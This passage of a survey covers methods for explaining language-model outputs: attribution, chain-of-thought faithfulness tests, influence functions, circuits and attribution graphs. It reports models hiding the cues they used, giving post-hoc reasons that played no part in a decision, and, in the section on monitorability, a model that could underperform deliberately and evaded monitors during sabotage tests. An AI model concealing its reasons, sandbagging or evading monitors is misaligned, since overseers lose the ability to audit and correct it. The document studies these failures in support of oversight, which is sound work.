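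Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. On this measure, which they call attribution coverage, CAGE scored higher than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40 per cent.

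CAGE's headline figure for faithfulness, 40 per cent, is for coverage, which mainly measures whether a method highlights the sentences that a person would consider necessary. If a model guessed the answer from one number, a faithful attribution would have low coverage. The deletion tests are therefore better evidence about what the models used. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons, but its average gains were smaller, at 16 per cent on the maths problems and 11 per cent on two other datasets. At least two of the five methods calculate attributions by replacing sentences with an end-of-text token. The deletion tests use the same replacement, so any distortion it causes could affect both the attributions and the tests.

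CAGE also discards evidence that counted against the output. A high income would normally make "Declined" less likely, but CAGE would set this negative influence to 0, so an applicant could not learn that her income had helped her. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative influences made the attributions considerably less faithful, because they can cancel out or grow unstable as they pass through the graph.

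The result goes deeper than a direct attribution because it includes intermediate steps, but those steps are all pieces of text. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction of how influence travels, not an interpretation of the model's internal computation. Attribution graphs built from features, by contrast, trace influence inside the network. CAGE can show which facts influenced an answer and through which sentences. If the model had written 57 per cent instead of 47, CAGE could trace the mistake to that sentence, but one would have to look at the model's internals to find out how the division went wrong.

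### Planted hints

An answer can depend on a sentence of written reasoning and also on things the reasoning doesn't mention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written text, and as unfaithful when that influence bypasses the text.

Researchers usually look for such shortcuts by planting a hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, when they showed that suggested answers in a prompt swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following steps:

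1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The disclosure rate is the number of cases that pass the fourth step divided by the number that pass the third. Cases where the hint had no effect do not count, since there was no influence to disclose.

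According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the written reasoning disclosed the hints a model had used in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning disclosed them in 69.7 per cent of these cases, according to his main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

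| Model | Disclosure rate, main judge | Disclosure rate, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The rise in DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate, from 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study to 74.8 per cent in Young's, cannot be read as progress, because Young worded his hints more explicitly, his judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Young's two scoring procedures also gave rates more than 30 percentage points apart for Qwen3.5-27B. The word search counted any mention of the hint, while the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. For hints that cited a professor, the rates were 97.3 per cent with the word search and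 53.9 per cent with the main judge. The models apparently often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason.

Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. The main judge found disclosure in 79.4 per cent of cases where the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent where it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The number of parameters a model used for each token was a weak predictor of its disclosure rate.

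The final answer shown to a user may be much less informative than the full reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and 0 per cent. An auditor who read this model's reasoning would usually find the hint, but an applicant who saw only its final answers would learn nothing about it.

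Chance can affect these rates, because a model might switch to the hinted option for a reason other than the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. A more basic limitation is that hint tests plant one known cue and look for one known effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points this out and proposes wider experiments with edited prompts. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. For example, a model may argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

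A model's later explanation of its output can omit even a reason that appeared in its own written reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in over 99 per cent of lists across 50 such questions. With an extreme reason inserted, such as hatred of humans, it appeared in only 26.4 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8 per cent of those from two Qwen3 models.

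When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, the models gave the extreme reason in 1.0 to 17.9 per cent of cases. They gave milder reasons, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, in 14.2 to 70.9 per cent. Other answers gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. The researchers seem to have also asked about runs where the item had stayed on the list, which would make the rates somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Still, a bank that asked its model afterwards why it had declined an application could easily get a respectable reason that played no part in the decision.

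### Which sentences changed the answer

Researchers use hint tests to find causes that the written reasoning omits, and resampling tests to find which of its sentences had an effect. To test a sentence, they have the model continue many times from just before it and many times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches each answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the difference in the probability of the answer that the model originally gave:

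effect of a step = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine checks. The first had no effect, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

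Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its effect on the answer's probability very likely exceeds 10 percentage points. In one set of maths solutions from a small Qwen model, only 1.8 per cent of the steps were consequential. A short explanation could therefore name the few steps that mattered, if somebody could find them without hundreds of repeated runs.

Reading the text of a solution does not seem to be enough to find its consequential steps. Du and colleagues used language models as judges, and the best one scored one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. After training for the task, the judges reached about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. On correct solutions, the trained judges reached only 10 to 20 per cent of the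 maximum.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had earlier used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to find out which kinds of sentence most affect the model's answer. They ran the model 100 times from each sentence and compared the distributions of answers, using only runs in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, since replacing a sentence with a paraphrase would show little about its effect. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effects, and calculations had smaller ones.

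A different test reversed this ranking. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations changed the answer most. The two results are compatible. Once a model has written "I will convert everything to euros", it will almost certainly do the conversion, so the calculation carries out a choice already made in the plan. An explanation that included only the calculations would omit that choice. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the main analysis covered 20 solutions by one model to ten maths problems.

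A step with no measured effect may still have been necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly on every run. Each intermediate result is necessary for the answer, but writing one down leaves the probability of a correct answer at 100 per cent because the model would have produced that result anyway. They also find that longer reasoning and larger models mostly increase the share of problems on which success is likely from the first step, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. This finding calls for similar caution, because every repeated run includes the rest of the reasoning and so does not show that the model could have answered without it.

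Du and colleagues combined resampling with a planted hint. They gave a small model 100 stories whose writers were widely agreed to have behaved badly, and added a cue suggesting that they had not. The model's agreement with the cue's verdict rose from 37 to 95 per cent, while the share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. So in most responses with the cue, no single step made much difference, even if one of them mentioned the cue. A disclosure test could score a response that mentioned the cue as faithful even though the written argument had little effect on the verdict.

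*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, its step-by-step reasoning in the two conditions was almost as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning changed clearly along with its answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer, but the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer.

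Resampling a model's written reasoning can show at which sentence the model settled on its answer, but not why it wrote that sentence. If the turning point in a refusal was "This applicant seems unreliable", the applicant would want to know what prompted that sentence. The cause might be a feature that responded to her name and isn't mentioned in the written reasoning.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing the written text with the network's internals. In each sentence, they select a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what followed, then trace the features that contributed to them. They build one graph from these traces and another from the model's representations of the sentences as written. They treat a large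 difference between the graphs as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested on four datasets, so internals seem to add evidence that the text lacks. However, the method's score does not identify the missing cause, and the datasets' labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness because nobody can look up a model's true reasons.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

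The results so far come mostly from small or openly available models, and they may not hold for the most capable ones. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that someone reading the model's reasoning is less likely to detect misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately perform badly without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

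These findings come largely from evaluations in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can conceal but not how often it does so in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But because Astra can conceal things, an auditor cannot treat the absence of a bad reason in the written reasoning as proof that there was none. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs methods beyond reading the reasoning.

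A model's design can also reduce how much reasoning appears as text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its values through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one readable token and the next. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps. An explanation of such a model's output would have to describe internal steps to cover reasoning that earlier models wrote down.

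### Tracing outputs to training data

Neither the application nor the written reasoning explains how the model came to treat debts as it does. Researchers try to explain this with training data attribution, which estimates how the output would differ if the model had not learned from a particular text. They could measure the difference directly by removing the text and retraining the model, but doing this for every text would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning models in 2017 and Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, estimate the difference without retraining.

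The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a measure f of the output, such as the gap between the scores for "Declined" and "Approved", and calculate its gradient ∇f, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect it.
2. For a training text z, calculate the gradient ∇L(z) of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It shows how the text pushed on each weight.
3. Adjust for the other training texts, which would push back if the weights moved. The matrix H, which describes how sharply the average loss over all n training texts curves around the final weights, provides this adjustment.
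4. Combine the three to estimate how removing z from n training texts would change f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of the probability of refusal, and learns from ten past applications, seven refused and three approved. If the loss is half the squared error, the best estimate is the average, 0.7. The gradient of the loss for a refused application is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and H is 1. Removing one refused application should therefore change the estimate by −0.3/10, from 0.7 to 0.67. Retraining on the other nine gives 6/9, or about 0.667, so the approximation is good. Removing an approved application should raise the estimate to 0.77, and retraining gives 0.778.

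The approximation fails for large groups of texts. Under the approximation, removing all seven refused applications would lower the estimate by seven times 0.03, to 0.49, but a model trained on only the three remaining approvals would estimate 0. For a language model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is seldom exactly true of a large network.

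The natural way to check these influence estimates is to retrain the model without a given text, but removing one text from a large collection usually changes the output less than a different random start to training would. Researchers can instead train many small models on different random subsets of the data, use the estimates to predict how the models' outputs will differ, and measure how well the predictions match. Accurate predictions for small models make the method more credible for large ones, but they do not confirm a particular claim about a large model that nobody has retrained.

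Some systems offer a substitute that takes less computation. For any output from Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues can retrieve the training texts that the model represents most similarly. They state that this shows similarity, not influence. In the tiny model, all ten past applications might look equally similar to a new one, yet the refusals raised the estimate and the approvals lowered it. If the training data contained a thousand near-copies of a lending policy, removing the most similar copy would probably change nothing. An auditor can use retrieved texts to form a guess about where a model learned something, but would need influence estimates or retraining to support a claim about causes.

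An influence estimate can identify which training texts made an output more likely without describing the network's internals, but it is easy to misread. Suppose that news reports about fraud strongly increased the probability of "Declined" for an honest applicant. Examining the internals could show that the reports had only strengthened a general association between the phrase "loan application" and the word "declined", and that no feature related to fraud was active when the model read her file. From the influence estimate alone, she might conclude that the model suspected her of fraud.

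## Experiments that trace causes inside the network

The complete record of a network's activations is too long to read, so researchers look for a shorter account that still predicts what the model does. They can remove parts of the network and check whether the rest behaves the same way, or build a more readable approximation of the network and trace influence through that.

### Finding a circuit

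Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that a bank's model uses to turn high repayments into refusals. She could take these steps:

1. Collect applications that the model declines, and choose a measure, such as the gap between the scores for "Declined" and "Approved".
2. Pair each application with a counterfactual version in which only the repayments differ, such as 300 euros a month instead of 1,410.
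3. Divide the network into components, such as feed-forward steps and attention heads (the parallel units within each attention step), and list the connections between them.
4. For each connection, substitute the value it carries on the counterfactual application, and record how much the gap changes.
5. Keep the connections with the largest effects and ablate the others.
6. Compare the gap in this reduced network with the original gap.

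The second step makes the circuit a contrastive explanation. A component that responds to the instruction "Answer in one word" does the same thing for both applications, so substituting its value changes nothing and the component drops out of the circuit. The reduced network still relies on that component's usual value, so the circuit may omit much of what the model needs to answer at all.

The fourth step takes one run of the model for every connection. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, count about 5 million connections for a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients instead:

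effect ≈ (v′ − v) × slope of the measure at v

where v is the value that the connection normally carries and v′ is its counterfactual value. This fails where the slope is flat at v but not further along, as it was for applicant B's income. The estimate for raising it from 2 to 5 would be 0, although her score would rise by 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposes also using slopes at points between the two values. For applicant B, the slope is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. In language models, this method found more faithful circuits than the simpler estimate.

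### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In a 2022 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits. They examined how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The circuit's attention heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name, "Mary". The researchers reported that the circuit accounted for 87 per cent of the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

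As *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* recounts, Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for judging the circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit is faithful if its score on the measure is close to the full network's.

It is complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the formal version, in which the researcher removes the same set of components K from both the circuit and the full network. The incompleteness score

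|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K within the circuit.

This test is meant to find backup components. Suppose the full network and a circuit containing component X both have a gap of 2.0. Removing X reduces the circuit's gap to 0 but the full network's gap only to 1.7, because a previously inactive component, Y, takes over. The circuit is faithful, but its incompleteness score is 1.7 because it omits Y. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small. When they ablated the heads that copied the name, other heads began copying it.

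Backup components can also make a real cause look unimportant. Ablating X in the full network would show an effect of only 0.3, even though X produced nearly the whole gap on the original run. An experimenter can correct for this by holding Y at its original, inactive value while ablating X. This resembles Halpern and Pearl's test of causation under a contingency, and it would show that X caused the refusal and Y did not. An explanation of this one refusal could then omit Y, but an auditor trying to prevent such refusals would still need to account for it.

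Minimality requires that every component in the circuit be necessary. Backups complicate this test too, because if X and Y are both in the circuit, removing either one has little effect. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a component as necessary if removing it made a difference after certain other components had been removed. Both tests involve searching through sets of components, so in practice researchers can check only some of those sets.

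Ablation can also miss components that cancel each other out. Suppose the circuit leaves out two components, one that widens the gap by 0.8 and one that narrows it by 0.8. Ablating both together has no effect, so the circuit passes the faithfulness test. It can also pass the completeness test, because the two still cancel in the full network whichever part of the circuit the researcher removes. Ablating them one at a time would reveal both. Omitting them may not harm an explanation of this application, but the circuit would give the wrong gap for an application that activated only one of them.

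Errors can cancel across prompts too. If the full network has a gap of 2.0 on each of two applications, and the circuit gives 3.0 on one and 1.0 on the other, the circuit's average matches the network's even though each prediction is off by 1.0. Comparing the circuit with the network on each prompt avoids this problem.

The scores also depend on how researchers carry out the ablation. Suppose a component supplies the same non-zero value for every application. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's answer, so a circuit that omits the component would score very low. Replacing its value with the one from another application would change nothing, so omitting the component would not lower the score. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments differ and finds, in tests on three published circuits, that faithfulness scores are highly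 sensitive to these differences. A figure such as 87 per cent therefore describes a circuit under one particular kind of ablation.

### Comparing methods with MIB

Researchers need fixed tasks, fixed counterfactual prompts and a common measure to compare circuit-finding methods fairly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides all three in a benchmark. Its four tasks are Wang's name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

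The benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a difference between two scores, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. In the loan case, if the gap is 2.0 for the full network, 0.2 with everything ablated and 1.64 for the circuit, then f = 1.44/1.8 = 0.8.

A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that worked against the output. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures, CPR and CMD. For each method, they find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. CPR is the area under this curve, so it is higher when a method finds components that strengthen the output. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it increases with any departure from the full network. A circuit with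 f = 1.2 adds to CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. CMD is more suitable for an auditor who wants to know how the model weighs evidence for and against an applicant.

Neither measure gives much weight to very small circuits. The size axis runs from 0 to 1, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections take up only a tenth of it. Even a tenth of the connections would be far too many to read. A method could therefore rank well in the benchmark without being the best at finding short explanations.

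Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. They also tested how well methods find where a model represents a given variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples for which the researcher specifies the variable in advance, did best on these tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

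This result counts against the assumption that features are always better units of explanation than neurons. It is less of a problem for researchers who don't yet know which variables to look for, because sparse autoencoders can still suggest candidates. The benchmark also cannot measure how close any method comes to the true circuit of an ordinary model, because nobody knows that circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to carry out the name task with a circuit they had specified, which gave them one case with a known answer.

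### How small a part reproduces the output

Most circuit studies concern narrow tasks and measure only the difference between two scores. Kervadec and colleagues measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce its whole output distribution on ordinary text. They used ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and several thousand Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each.

Their method starts from the vector that produces the next token and works backwards. At each step it adds the most important connection available, judging importance by the size of the vector that the connection carries relative to the others arriving at the same point. Once the subgraph reaches a chosen size, they set all the other connections to zero and compare the two distributions:

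distance = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

where P(v) is the full model's probability for token v and P̂(v) is the subgraph's. If the full model gives "Declined" 0.7 and "Approved" 0.3, and the subgraph gives 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. The subgraph would have the right answer as its favourite while greatly overstating the model's confidence.

About 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to recover the most probable token. About 1 per cent recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60 per cent of the probability, and a closer match took roughly ten times as many. In the model with 5 million connections, those shares are 5,000 and 50,000 connections. So even a very sparse subgraph is far too large to give to an applicant, and nobody has yet described what its parts do.

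The smallest useful subgraphs were also similar from one text to another. In one model, a fifth of the components accounted for 80 per cent of the connections in these subgraphs. A component involved in almost every prediction may be essential to an answer without explaining why the model gave that answer rather than another.

The amount needed also varied with the prompt. It tended to be larger when the model was uncertain and smaller when the predicted word was common, although both correlations were modest. A fixed limit on the size of explanations would therefore leave out more for some outputs than for others.

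Kervadec and colleagues chose connections by the size of the vectors they carry, which does not directly test causation. They acknowledge this but argue that intervening on millions of connections for thousands of texts would take far too much computation. A better search might find smaller subgraphs, so their figures are best read as upper limits on subgraph size. Setting connections to zero may also put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

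### From circuits to attribution graphs

An attention head or a feed-forward step can do many unrelated jobs, so even a small circuit made of these components can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for building graphs from features instead. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

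They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using features. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward step in that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(W_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_k is the running vector at layer k, a_k contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the feed-forward output at layer ℓ. W and D are the transcoder's weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

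Substituting the features for the feed-forward steps, with attention working as usual, gives the *replacement model*. For the research model, the best replacement had the same most probable next token as the original in about 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80 per cent confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. The replacement can diverge from the original because small errors in one layer can grow in later layers.

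To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which corrects these errors for one prompt. At each layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the real feed-forward output and its imitation, and add it back as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the features are right.

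The attribution graph for the prompt has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible output tokens. The weight of the connection from a feature s to a later node t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the feature's activation and w(s → t) is the effect of one unit of it on t. If a "heavy debt" feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the input of a "say Declined" feature, the weight is 0.6. The weights arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for all of it. But nothing leads into an error node, so any influence traced to one ends there without an explanation.

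### Reading a graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital to activate features that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

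The researchers greatly simplify the graph by pruning it, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the connections responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. They then group features with similar roles by hand, and often leave out necessary but uninteresting ones, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

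In one example, the model had to complete an acronym, and Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph to four different sizes:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 made it much easier to read and lowered its completeness score by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues did not score the even simpler diagrams they drew by hand, so it is unclear how much of the influence those capture.

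### What the scores measure

Influence has a specific meaning in these scores. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each connection weight, ignoring its sign, and rescale the weights so that those arriving at each node add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its weights, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the matrix of total influence is

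B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. Partly explained steps count toward the completeness score even if a path later ends at an error node.

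Consider a simple chain in which a token activates one feature, which activates a second feature, which raises the score for "Declined". At each of the three steps, 80 per cent of the influence comes from the previous node and 20 per cent from an error node. The replacement score is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so one can trace about 51 per cent of the influence back to the token. The errors account for the other 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 = 0.488. The completeness score is 0.80, because every node receives 80 per cent of its input from the previous node. The same graph therefore looks either fairly complete or only half complete, depending on which score one reports.

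Shortcuts raise the replacement score. If "Declined" received 40 per cent of its influence directly from the token and 40 per cent through the two features, the replacement score would be 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.656, while the completeness score would still be 0.80.

A published example shows a similar pattern. On one prompt, a graph built from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs were almost equally complete at each step, but paths through per-layer graphs are usually longer. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The formula for a simple chain gives 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores, though the path lengths and scores come from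 different prompts.

This kind of explanation therefore becomes less reliable the further back it goes. An account that stops at the last feature before the output may rest on good evidence, but one that goes back to the words in the application depends on several steps, each with its own errors.

The replacement score ignores the signs of influences, so two large influences in opposite directions both count in full. This keeps components that cancel out visible, but it means that a replacement score of 0.51 is not 51 per cent of the final score for "Declined". A score of 0.51 also does not mean that the graph would predict 51 per cent of outputs correctly.

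### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different means. Researchers therefore use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

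Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right size but the wrong last digit. An explanation that named only one of these paths would be true but would not account for the answer.

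Ameisen and colleagues had less success when they applied the tests more generally. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the research model. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to what a feature does in the next few layers than to its effect on the final output.

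Some of the tests are also easier to pass than they seem. When the attention patterns are held fixed, one feature is nearly guaranteed by the arithmetic to have the predicted direct effect on another, so only the later effects are informative. To change the output, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. They may have needed such large changes because the features capture only part of the mechanism, but these changes also make the intervention less like what happens in normal use.

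A sparse graph can thus be easy to read and still misdescribe the model, so readability and faithfulness need separate tests. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model answers "Denmark". The graph from separate transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder combined these features in the first layer, which makes the graph simpler. But if features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other across layers in the original model, the simpler graph omits that interaction. In the research model, larger transcoders had more interpretable features, but their responses to interventions matched the original model's slightly less well.

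The same concern applies to circuits found in weight-sparse models. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They pruned these models to find small circuits for simple tasks, and the circuits' parts often matched recognisable concepts. But pruning selects a small part of the model that can perform the task, and the full model may perform it in another way, or in several ways at once. Testing the circuit and the full model with the same interventions could show whether they work alike. Even a faithful circuit would explain only the sparse model, and Gao and colleagues' results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones were preliminary.

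### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgment, not a measured success rate. They published the successful cases, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They warn that anyone using the method to check a model for dangerous reasoning would quite likely miss it.

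A major reason for failure is that the graphs do not explain attention patterns. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph omits the important step, in which the model attends to that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt". In a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. For a loan application, a graph might show that the figure 1,410 influenced the refusal, but not why the model treated that figure as the repayments rather than the income.

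To remedy this, Ameisen and colleagues suggested attributing attention to pairs of features. This is possible because how much one position attends to another depends on a product of two vectors, one from each position. In the example, the pair might be a feature for "Aunt" at the last position and one for "comes after Aunt" at the earlier "Sally". But 200 features at each position would give 40,000 pairs. Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic later extended attribution graphs to break attention down into contributions from pairs of features. The graph can now include causes of the attention pattern, which fills a gap in depth, but the reader has many more causes to consider.

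Other failures come from the features themselves. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Auditors are especially likely to care about unusual inputs like this one, and the transcoder is least reliable on them.

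The graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. An explanation of why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan has to include this suppression. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing this prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. They needed the comparison because the graph for the Jordan prompt alone would have left those features out.

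### Automatic descriptions

Features are often more specific than the concepts people want to use in an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore had to group features and label the groups by hand, which takes time and leaves room for subjective choices.

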